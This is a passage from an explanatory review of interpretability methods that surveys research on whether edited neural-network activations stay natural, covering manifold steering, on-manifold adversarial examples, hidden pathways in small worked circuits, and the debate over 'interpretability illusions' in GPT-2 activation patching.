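The diffusion model receives only the noisy activation, so the repair can also undo part of the intended edit. Luo and colleagues scored the resulting text, which is a good test for steering. Testing a concept edit would also require applying the probe again after the repair, to check that the concept still has its requested value. Luo and colleagues suggest also giving the diffusion model the activation without noise, which might preserve more of that activation. Their current version treats each word's activation separately,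 so it can't detect an implausible combination of activations across a sentence.

Training a diffusion model requires many activations but no concept labels. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one high-end graphics processor, and larger diffusion models did better. A language model can supply a billion activations from ordinary web text. The larger of the two X-ray collections that Laguna and colleagues used has 54,276 images, so it would supply only that many activations at the edited layer.

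### Following the curve of natural activations

For some concepts, the natural activations form a simple shape that researchers can map directly. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched that distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

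They then tried to move the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500. The usual method adds half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700, which moves the activation in a straight line off the fitted curve. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted spread was far too wide, even though the edit was meant to change only the mean. Moving the activation along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

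Sarfati and colleagues trained probes that identified the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but steering along the difference between the probe weights for 700 and for 300 again took the activations off the curve. A probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means lost accuracy on means further away, so no single probe direction was right for the whole range. Combining many local probes into a smoothly changing direction preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

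The same thing happens with everyday concepts. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The seven days formed a loop in their usual order. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, at roughly the same distance from all seven days.

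Wurgaft and colleagues compared movement along straight lines with movement along the curve, using 50 points on each path. Along the curve, the model's answer changed from one day to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some of the tasks unrelated words became more likely than any single correct kind of answer near the middle. They also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far the outputs along each path strayed from it. Lower values mean more natural outputs:

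| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curve reduced the departure by a factor of 2.8. A reverse test also supported the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and the activations they found lay closer to the fitted curve than a straight line did. The match was good for weekdays, months and letters but only moderate for ages.

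In a small video model of a car in a valley, the activation was moved from one position of the car to another, along either the curve or the straight line, and the intermediate activations were decoded into images. Along the curve, the images showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, they showed blurred or ambiguous cars, then a sudden jump to the destination.

Both paths have the same endpoints, however, so the choice of path makes no difference when someone replaces the average activation for Tuesday with the average for Friday. The curve is useful for partial changes, or when the requested value lies between two known ones. Researchers can also use it to check a probe-guided edit, whose endpoint may be far from the curve.

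Wurgaft and colleagues connect this method to the choice of distance. Let p(z) be the density of natural activations at z, up to a constant factor. They define a distance in which each small step costs its straight-line length divided by

√(α·p(z) + β),

where α and β are positive constants. Steps through empty regions are therefore expensive, and the shortest route bends to stay where natural activations are common. The Mahalanobis distance uses the same scale everywhere, while this one changes from place to place and can describe a ring. The fitted curve is a practical substitute for computing p(z) in thousands of dimensions.

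The substitute needs a good deal of prior knowledge: labelled activations for every value of the concept, the order of the values, and whether that order loops back to its start (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, 2026). The method also has no path for an activation off the curve. Weekdays and ages meet these conditions easily. There is no agreed order for the values of a concept like flattery, and Wurgaft and colleagues say that such concepts remain untested. They also studied only the next word, not longer answers.

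Even an edit that follows the curve can create a new combination. According to Oozeer and colleagues, the procedure replaces the part of the activation in a 64-dimensional subspace and keeps the rest from the original input. This is a form of patching, so Grant and colleagues' theorem applies. The replaced and kept parts may each be natural yet never occur together.

Oozeer and colleagues replace the fitted curve with a learned distance. They train an encoder, a small network that turns each activation into a shorter vector, so that two vectors are far apart when the model's output probabilities for the two activations differ greatly. They then search for the shortest path under this distance. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days, but the prompts don't need labels and the answers don't need an order. On Wurgaft and colleagues' tasks, its outputs were more natural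 than those of the straight line and the fitted curve for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have many more possible answers. The weekday result is based on only 49 distinct questions, each in 21 wordings.

The new method also replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the other two replace only the part in the 64-dimensional subspace. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison uneven. The encoder learns from outputs, so its distance does not directly penalize leaving the natural activations. An activation unlike any the network normally computes can count as close to a natural one if it gives the same output.

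## Can an edit be plausible and still adversarial?

Even if a method made every edited activation as likely as a natural one, the output could still be wrong. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of real photographs. The activations for those photographs are natural by definition, so an edit that produces one of these activations is plausible, but the downstream layers still make a mistake.

### Mistakes within the data distribution

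Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for mistakes of this kind in images. They call the set of realistic images the manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic altered image x′ that the classifier mislabels even though the original label y is still the most probable one:

f(x′) ≠ y, and p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′.

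The second condition excludes changes that turn a 5 into a genuine 6.

One of their data sets contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Because they knew how the letters were made, they could find the realistic letter closest to any altered image. They first used an ordinary attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For almost every attacked image, the closest realistic letter was the original one. The attack had moved the image away from the realistic letters at nearly a right angle, rather than along them towards a different letter.

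They then searched a decoder's codes instead of the pixels, as the C-CHVAE and NAE methods do. For handwritten characters and clothing, where nobody knows the true manifold, they trained a separate generative model for each class, so that the model for 8s should produce only 8s. They still found adversarial examples, although these were much harder to find. A person could describe the changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. The learned models were imperfect, and some results, including a misshapen A, were not quite realistic.

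Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors. As they increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, the error rate on new images and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, though the link was weaker for images of clothing. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. If the same holds for downstream layers, more training data would make plausible edits safer but do little for off-distribution ones.

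The ordinary error rate also gives a rough idea of the risk. If edited activations are distributed like natural ones, and the search objective doesn't include the output, the downstream layers should fail on them about as often as on real inputs. A search that does include the output, like that of Abid and colleagues, could find those failures much more often.

In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe how a search for a plausible counterfactual can end in an image that the classifier mislabels. Suppose a number t runs from 0 for a typical 8 to 1 for a typical 6, and an image actually shows a 6 once t passes 0.5. If the classifier changes its label at 0.4, a search that starts from an 8 stops just past 0.4. The classifier labels the resulting image "6", and the image is realistic, but it lacks the features of a real 6. A concept edit can stop short in the same way if the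 probe's output switches too early. Natural activations just past the probe's threshold would then mostly come from inputs without the concept.

### A distance built from robust features

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that earlier methods for explaining image classifiers often produce adversarial examples even though they search through a generative model. They give three reasons. A search that ignores how the generator bends space can reach codes that decode to unrealistic images, such as a leaf with an unnatural spike. A search that moves in small steps from the original image can get stuck in the first region with the desired label, even if the classifier is wrong there. And a powerful generator can produce images that exploit flaws in the distance measure.

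Their alternative measures distance with a second network that has had adversarial training, meaning that its training included images altered by an attacker but still carrying their correct labels. Small adversarial changes have much less effect on such a network, and earlier research found that its features match human judgements of similarity better. Zaher and colleagues represent a counterfactual as the end of a path of images x₀, x₁, …, x_T, where x₀ is the original. The cost of the path is

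E = (T/2) Σᵢ Σₖ ‖rₖ(xᵢ₊₁) − rₖ(xᵢ)‖² / Nₖ,

where rₖ(x) is the robust network's activation at layer k and Nₖ is the number of units in that layer. Because the jumps are squared, the cheapest path spreads the change evenly over its steps.

The search starts with a path from the original image, say a cat, to a real image of the target class, say a dog. For the first 200 steps, it adjusts only the images in between. For the next 300, it also moves the endpoint, adding a penalty if the classifier no longer labels it "dog". At intervals, it replaces the endpoint with the image on the path that is closest to the cat and still labeled "dog", so the endpoint moves from the real dog image toward the cat.

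Zaher and colleagues compared this method, called PCG, with four others on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The table also gives two Fréchet distances between the counterfactuals and real images of the target class, one computed from an ordinary network's features and one from a robust network's. Lower distances are better. The semantic margin uses another robust network to compare each counterfactual with its 16 nearest training images from the target class and its 16 nearest from other classes. It is positive if the target-class images are closer on average.

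| Method | Distance guiding the search | Label changed | Fréchet, ordinary | Fréchet, robust | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Pixels | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| VSGD | None | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | Pixels, adjusted for the generator | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | Features of the classifier being explained | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| PCG | Features of a robust network | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

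Every method nearly always changed the label, and the one that did so most often had the worst semantic margin. The Fréchet distance computed from ordinary features also understates the differences between methods. RSGD-C's distance is about one and a half times PCG's with ordinary features, but about three times PCG's with robust features.

The comparison has weaknesses. Two of the measures use robust features, which PCG is designed to favour, although the margin comes from a different network than the one that guides the search. In a separate test of what appears to be the same setup, PCG's margin was 0.42, still far above the others. PCG also starts from a real image of the target class, while the other methods start from the original, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the distance from that of the starting point. Comparing paths with the same two endpoints does isolate the distance,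 and there robust features gave smooth changes, while ordinary features gave fading and abrupt jumps between classes.

The starting point probably matters a lot. Zaher and colleagues describe their distance as penalising adversarial directions, but by their formula a change adds little distance if the robust network's activations hardly respond to it. An imperceptible change that fools only the ordinary classifier could therefore add almost none. The other methods evidently failed in a different way, since by the robust distance their animal images were roughly six to nine times as far from the originals as PCG's. So the distance can expose distorted images, but it may not exclude every attack on its own.

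### Can a distance separate explanations from attacks?

Zaher and colleagues agree with Browne and Swift that plausibility doesn't separate explanations from attacks, since some adversarial examples are realistic. But Browne and Swift also hold that no distance measure can separate them, and Zaher and colleagues disagree. They think a search that uses a distance built from robust features can find changes that are meaningful to people. Freiesleben had left open whether a better distance would produce fewer adversarial examples. These results suggest that it can, at least for images and when the search also has a good starting point.

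Browne and Swift could accept much of this. The robust network learned from labelled images, and its training assumed that small alterations leave the right label unchanged, so its distance measure depends on human judgements about what an image shows. The experiments show that researchers can put some of the meaning into the distance measure, but not that meaning is unnecessary.

The results also don't apply directly to concept edits, because Zaher and colleagues search the codes of an image generator, not the hidden layer of a classifier. Every code they try produces a complete image that a person can inspect and that passes through all the classifier's layers. An edited activation skips the early layers and may have no corresponding image, in which case there is nothing to measure with a robust image network.

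The warning about distance does apply to concept edits. RSGD-C measures distance with the features of the classifier it explains, and its semantic margin was close to zero. Most concept-editing methods also measure distance in the network they edit. One check that doesn't rely on the size of the edit is to find the real photographs whose activations are closest to the edited activation and ask people whether those photographs show the concept. This check still uses the network's own distance to select the photographs.

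### An ordinary activation from the wrong image

Distances between activations can disagree completely with how images look. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image and an unrelated "guide" image and altered the source until its activation matched the guide's. They looked for the image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − h(x_guide)‖²,

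while no pixel could change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, a picture of a car produced almost the same activation as a picture of a dog, although it still looked like the original car.

At a late layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier, the average distance between the altered image's activation and the guide's fell to 12% of its starting value. The objective didn't include labels, but in a test of 100 random pairs the classifier gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time and never gave it the source's. Matching was harder in earlier layers, and 66% of the distance remained at the second convolutional layer.

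The altered images' activations also passed tests of plausibility. In 71% of the pairs tested, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among natural activations. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian to natural activations around the guide, and the altered image's activation matched it about as well as nearby natural activations did. Activations from an ordinary attack on the label matched the natural activations around them much less well. A check for off-distribution activations might therefore catch the ordinary attack and miss this one.

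The mistake happens in the earlier layers, which give a car an activation that is normal for a dog. The downstream layers then classify that activation as "dog", as they should. A probe on the same layer would presumably also be wrong and detect the dog's concepts.

This makes it harder to find a true label for an edited activation z′. People could label real photographs with activations similar to z′, or an image x′ found by searching for one that produces z′. The photographs are better evidence, because nobody optimised them to match. If Sabour and colleagues' method works for z′, the search could return a car, a dog or almost anything else, depending on where it starts.

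The method sometimes failed on handwritten characters and low-resolution images unless the changes were large enough to see. It also worked on networks with random weights, which suggests that the cause lies partly in the architecture and not only in what a network learns.

### Replacing the whole activation

The surest way to get a plausible activation is to take one from another real input. Suppose the network computes h(x₁) from a photograph of an otter, and we replace it with h(x₂) from a photograph of a grizzly. The edited activation is natural, but the output is now g(h(x₂)), the network's ordinary output for the grizzly photograph. Nothing from the otter photograph remains in the computation, so the result is not a counterfactual about the otter.

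Suppose the activation has two units, one for fierceness and one for how much water is in the background, and the network answers "bear" when its output, 3 minus the water value, is positive. The otter's activation is (1, 5), so the output is −2. The grizzly's is (4, 0), so the output is 3. Replacing the otter's activation with the grizzly's raises fierceness and changes the label, but fierceness has no effect on the output. Changing only the otter's fierceness gives (4, 5), and the output is still −2.

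In Freiesleben's terms, an alternative that isn't as close as possible shows only a sufficient condition for a different output, not a necessary one. The grizzly's features together are sufficient for "bear", but the swap doesn't show which of them were needed. The closer edit, (4, 5), may be less plausible, though, if the training photographs contain few fierce animals in water, so making an edit closer can also make it less plausible.

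PCG starts from a real image of the target class, as a swap does, and then pulls the endpoint back towards the original. When Zaher and colleagues gave the target label very little weight, the counterfactuals stayed close to the original but only 37% kept the target label. When they increased the weight during the search, 95% kept it. The final image also depended little on the starting example. For cats changed into dogs, the results from 15 different starting dogs were about a fifth as far apart as random pairs of dog photographs.

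### Predictive features that people don't recognise

An edit could also be plausible, close to the original and consistent with how the network normally behaves, but act through something no person would call by the concept's name. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many adversarial perturbations work like this. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input.

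In the earlier two-unit Gaussian example, the concept raised the averages by 20 and 0.2, and the standard deviations were 10 and 1. After scaling, the averages of y·f are 0.71 and 0.10, so both units are useful. If an attacker can shift each unit by 1 before scaling, these averages fall to 0.64 and −0.90, so only the first unit is robust. For Gaussian classes, Ilyas and colleagues prove that this vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's straight-line distance and distance measured in standard deviations.

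To test whether real networks use such features, they altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, then used that label for training. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled a cat, so the new labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

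A harder version changed labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. The visible features then consistently predicted the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would fail on ordinary images. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also predicts the labels of unaltered images.

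This doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool a classifier but can't be used to train a new network to classify ordinary images. "Unrecognisable" may also be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them.

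Suppose the probe for "fierce" partly reads a fine texture that is common in photographs of grizzlies, and the downstream layers use the same texture. An edit that raises the probe's reading would then change the label to "grizzly bear". The edit correctly shows that the network relies on whatever the probe reads, but reporting that the network relies on fierceness would be misleading. Ilyas and colleagues conclude more generally that as long as models depend on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

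Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead attribute adversarial examples to superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units, so the features' directions have to overlap. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.2, the target appears to rise by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, although nothing has activated it directly. Few features are active at once on real inputs, so this interference usually stays small.

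In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from a full-sized image classifier is less direct because Gorton and Lewis couldn't control its superposition. They relied instead on the finding that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately.

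If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an edit that works through an unfamiliar feature can reveal a signal that the network uses on real inputs. If adversarial examples come from interference instead, the edit may only reveal which features happen to share directions. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues can't distinguish the two explanations, because Gorton and Lewis expect the same result. They think the perturbations contain mixtures of features that are useful in their own right.

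Researchers could adapt the experiment to concept edits by training new downstream layers on edited activations, labelled with the original network's outputs, and testing them on natural activations. If the new layers failed, that would suggest that the edits exploit a quirk of the original downstream layers, as Nakkiran's perturbations do. If they succeeded, that would show that the edits carry information that predicts the right label, but that information could still be the texture. Testing whether the network uses fierceness would also require photographs in which the animal looks more or less fierce to people while the texture stays the same.

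## Does the edit work through the computation the network normally uses?

The label on the bear photograph may have changed because the downstream layers use fierceness, or because the edit switched on a hidden pathway. Showing that the edited activation is unlikely doesn't decide between these explanations, because the downstream layers may be unaffected by whatever makes it unlikely. Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect the researcher's claim about the network. They call it pernicious if it can mislead the researcher, because the edit either works through a hidden pathway or also changes the network's behaviour in situations nobody tested.

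### Departures that make no difference

In the earlier two-unit example, the downstream layers subtract the second number from the first. Adding 100 to both numbers turns (1, 1) into (101, 101), which could be far from every natural activation, but the output is still 0. Grant and colleagues call the set of such changes the behavioural null space. For downstream layers g and a set X of activations, a shift v belongs to it if

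g(x + v) = g(x) for every x in X.

An edit can therefore be informative without being plausible. If it changes the output for the right reason and also adds 100 to both numbers, the addition doesn't invalidate the result. Null spaces can be large, because layers often feed into smaller ones. If a layer of 256 units feeds into a layer of 50, the null space of the weights between them has at least 206 dimensions.

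Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested. After the shift, the two units contribute 101 and −101 to the output instead of 1 and −1, so a researcher studying each unit's contribution would get a misleading answer. A change can also alter a layer partway through g but cancel out before the output.

Grant and colleagues also describe a feature that affects the output only through its sign. For example, the feature might be 5 for large animals and 1 for small ones. Copying the 1 into a large animal's activation creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the feature is still positive. Although this edit is harmless, the shift of −4 isn't in the null space for all animals, because it would turn a small animal's 1 into −3 and change the output. A test that applied the same shift to other activations would wrongly flag the edit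 as harmful.

### A unit that natural activations never switch on

To show how an edit can give the expected label through a hidden pathway, Grant and colleagues built a small circuit. It takes an activation of four numbers and computes three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75z₁ + 0.25z₂ + 0.5z₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, z₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The edit adds the class-A average minus the class-B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

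| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the natural A activations: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

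The network now labels both class-B activations as A. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the whole score comes from u₃, which is 0 on all four natural activations, so the edit has not supplied what the network normally uses to recognise A. Neither the label nor the score shows this, because the score of 0.5 matches that of a natural A.

For (0, 0, 1, 1), the score comes from u₁, which the network also uses for the natural activation (1, 0, 1, 0). But u₁ would be 0 if the edited activation's fourth number were not still 0.5, a leftover from class B. That number is 0 in both natural A activations.

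Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of the class-A activations, the set of all their weighted averages. Here the hull is the line segment between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). They report that this projection undoes the flip through u₃, and they take this as confirmation that the flip happened because the edit had moved the activation away from natural ones.

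The numbers support the weaker conclusion that whether a flip survives projection can depend on the mix of examples in the data, even when the circuit is the same. For both edited activations, the nearest point in the hull is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so the projection also undoes the flip that went through u₁. This point is the average of the two natural A activations, and it scores 0, so the network doesn't treat it as an A. Every other point on the segment has a positive score. If (1, 0, 1, 0) had made up 60% of the class-A data instead of half, the projection would have ended at (0.6, 0.4, 1, 0), which scores 0.05, and both flips would have survived.

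### A change that shows only in some contexts

A hidden pathway can also affect the output later, in a situation that the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues add a final layer to the circuit, which also receives a number c from elsewhere in the network. It computes three scores and picks the highest, with A winning a tie against B:

- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + c − 1

After the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0), u₃ is 0.5 and the other units are 0. A and B both score 0.25, and C scores c − 0.5. The label is therefore A when c is below 0.75 and C when c is above it.

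On natural activations u₃ is always 0, so C scores c − 1 and beats B's fixed score of 0.25 only when c is above 1.25. (Grant and colleagues give this threshold as 1, but their weights make it 1.25.) When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit therefore produces a label that the network would give to no natural activation. A researcher who ran every test with c at 0 would see the edit succeed every time.

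They call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every possible context, which they consider infeasible. They recommend testing several contexts and reporting any departure that lies outside the null space.

### Two unrelated directions joined into one

The edit in the circuit reached its hidden unit by accident. A search that optimises an edit for its effect on the output is more likely to find such a route. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies this problem in distributed alignment search, the method that learns which directions of an activation to copy by checking the network's output.

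Copying along a direction v of length 1 replaces the amount of v in an activation z with the amount in a source activation zₛ:

z′ = z + (v·zₛ − v·z)v.

The copy changes the output only if the two activations differ along v and the downstream layers respond to v. But these two properties can come from unrelated parts of v. One part, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, differs between inputs but doesn't affect the downstream layers. The other, which they call dormant, hardly differs between inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

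Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2z₂ + z₃, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries x to the output. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and copy in parts of the activation from x = 5. Copying only the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), and copying only the second leaves (1, 0, 1), so the output is 1 in both cases. Copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between these units, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. This direction therefore seems to carry x to the output, but on real inputs x reaches the output only through the third unit.

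Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The model uses the order of the names to pick the right one, and they searched two places for a direction that carries this order. One was the feed-forward block of layer 8, a group of 3,072 hidden units that earlier research had found to matter little for this task. The other was the residual stream after that layer, a running total of 768 numbers that the model's parts read from and add to. The feed-forward block passes on only 768 numbers, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect.

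The table shows the percentage by which copying from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the gap between the model's scores for the two names. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they copied | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
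| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. Copying the whole activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, although the part with no effect of its own is less clearly defined there. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later part of the model, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that doesn't affect three attention heads known to matter for this task.

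They found a similar pattern in the larger GPT-2 XL, where a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They argue that a dormant route helps explain an earlier puzzle about fact editing: researchers can overwrite a fact by changing a layer's weights, even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two parts of a model that pass information through the residual stream. This requires only one direction that can write the right signal and another along which the block's activations differ between the inputs. They found an effective direction even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

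An edit guided by a probe could have the same problem, even without a search over outputs. Least squares can give a very large weight to a direction along which the activations hardly vary, as Emneby and colleagues' formula shows. If that direction is dormant, an edit along the probe's weights would move the activations along it.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They consider the results simply facts about how networks represent information.

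Their argument starts from the small network that outputs x. If we describe its activation using rotated axes that include (1, 1, 0)/√2, the network computes x − x + x. The supposedly illusory direction carries the first x, and another direction normally cancels it. Described this way, the network copies its input in two ways, and there is no mathematical reason to treat the original axes as the correct ones. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded this for the small network, but they reply that in a real model the boundaries between attention heads and feed-forward blocks are meaningful, because these parts do different jobs.

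Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for a disconnected part rejects the direction that everyone agrees is correct, (0, 0, 1). The downstream weights are (0, 2, 1), so changes along (0, −1, 2) don't affect the output, and part of (0, 0, 1) lies along that vector. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along what remains, from an input of 5 to an input of 1, raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. This is only 20% of the original effect, so the correct direction looks like an illusion.

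This calculation uses the remaining vector at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define the check as copying along the direction that the vector spans, which requires a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to length 1 to make the problem worse, but here it gives an output of exactly 5, so the correct direction passes. Unfortunately, (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too, with the same output. The network has a single output number, so the part of any direction that affects the output must point along (0, 2, 1), and the check can't distinguish between directions in such a small network. It is more useful in GPT-2's feed-forward block, which passes on 768 numbers.

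Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. Copying along the direction in the feed-forward block made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues see the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. The gap between the two names' scores can also shrink a lot without changing the answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, half the gap disappears. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the training may have produced a direction that only inserts one particular answer.

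Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the objection about the 4.2%. They argue that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the same signal, so one part that consistently removes nearly half the gap is important, and three such parts would change the answer. Wu and colleagues got about 4% and 70% when they repeated the search, so the measurements aren't in dispute.

Grant and colleagues give a numerical example of cancelling directions. A network outputs z₁ − z₂ + ½z₃ + ½z₄, and z₁ and z₂ are always equal on real inputs, so they cancel. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only z₂ from the second activation into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which changes the output to −1, the same as the second activation's output. Copying z₁ and z₂ together gives (3, 3, 1, 1), and the output stays at 1.

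If the feed-forward block in GPT-2 works like this, the learned direction is a real part of the block's computation, but its effect normally disappears. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found effective directions with random weights. Either way, a concept edit along a direction in the block can push the model towards the other name, even though the block normally contributes little information about which name came first.

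### Mappings that can fit any network

Distributed alignment search usually copies part of an activation from another input along straight directions. A more flexible version uses a nonlinear mapping to recode the whole activation, copies some of the new numbers from another input, and turns the result back into an activation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, this method can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm for the task it solves.

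The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always give different activations, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. It also assumes that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers and that the network solves the task. Because each activation then identifies its input, the mapping can work like a lookup table. It can find the algorithm's output after the copy and return an activation that produces that output, regardless of how the network normally solves the task.

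Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings on Pythia, a family of language models, with the same kind of sentences about two names. The mappings reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex mapping worked almost perfectly from the start. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

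The nonlinear mappings failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names. But they worked on new sentences that used names from the training sentences, so an ordinary test set wouldn't have exposed the problem.

This result doesn't apply directly to Laguna and colleagues' edits, because their probes learn from concept labels rather than the network's output. But it shows why greater success with a more flexible method is hard to interpret. Using only linear methods would help, but it could miss concepts that a network stores nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no case where a pretrained large language model stored a variable nonlinearly and used it in its computation. Sutter and colleagues cite several papers as strong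 evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

Linear methods can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes edits that combine a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. Suppose one unit is −2 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 2 if it is a woman, and the later layers ignore it. Another unit is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". We take the component along the direction halfway between the two units from "the woman", (2, −1), and use it to replace the same component in "the man", (−2, −1). The result is (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The edit makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural.

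Unlike in Makelov and colleagues' example, the direction controlling the output isn't dormant. The model uses it for every singular and plural subject, and its new value of 1 is normal. Distributed alignment search, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations, found such combinations in real language models for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

### Checking which route an edit took

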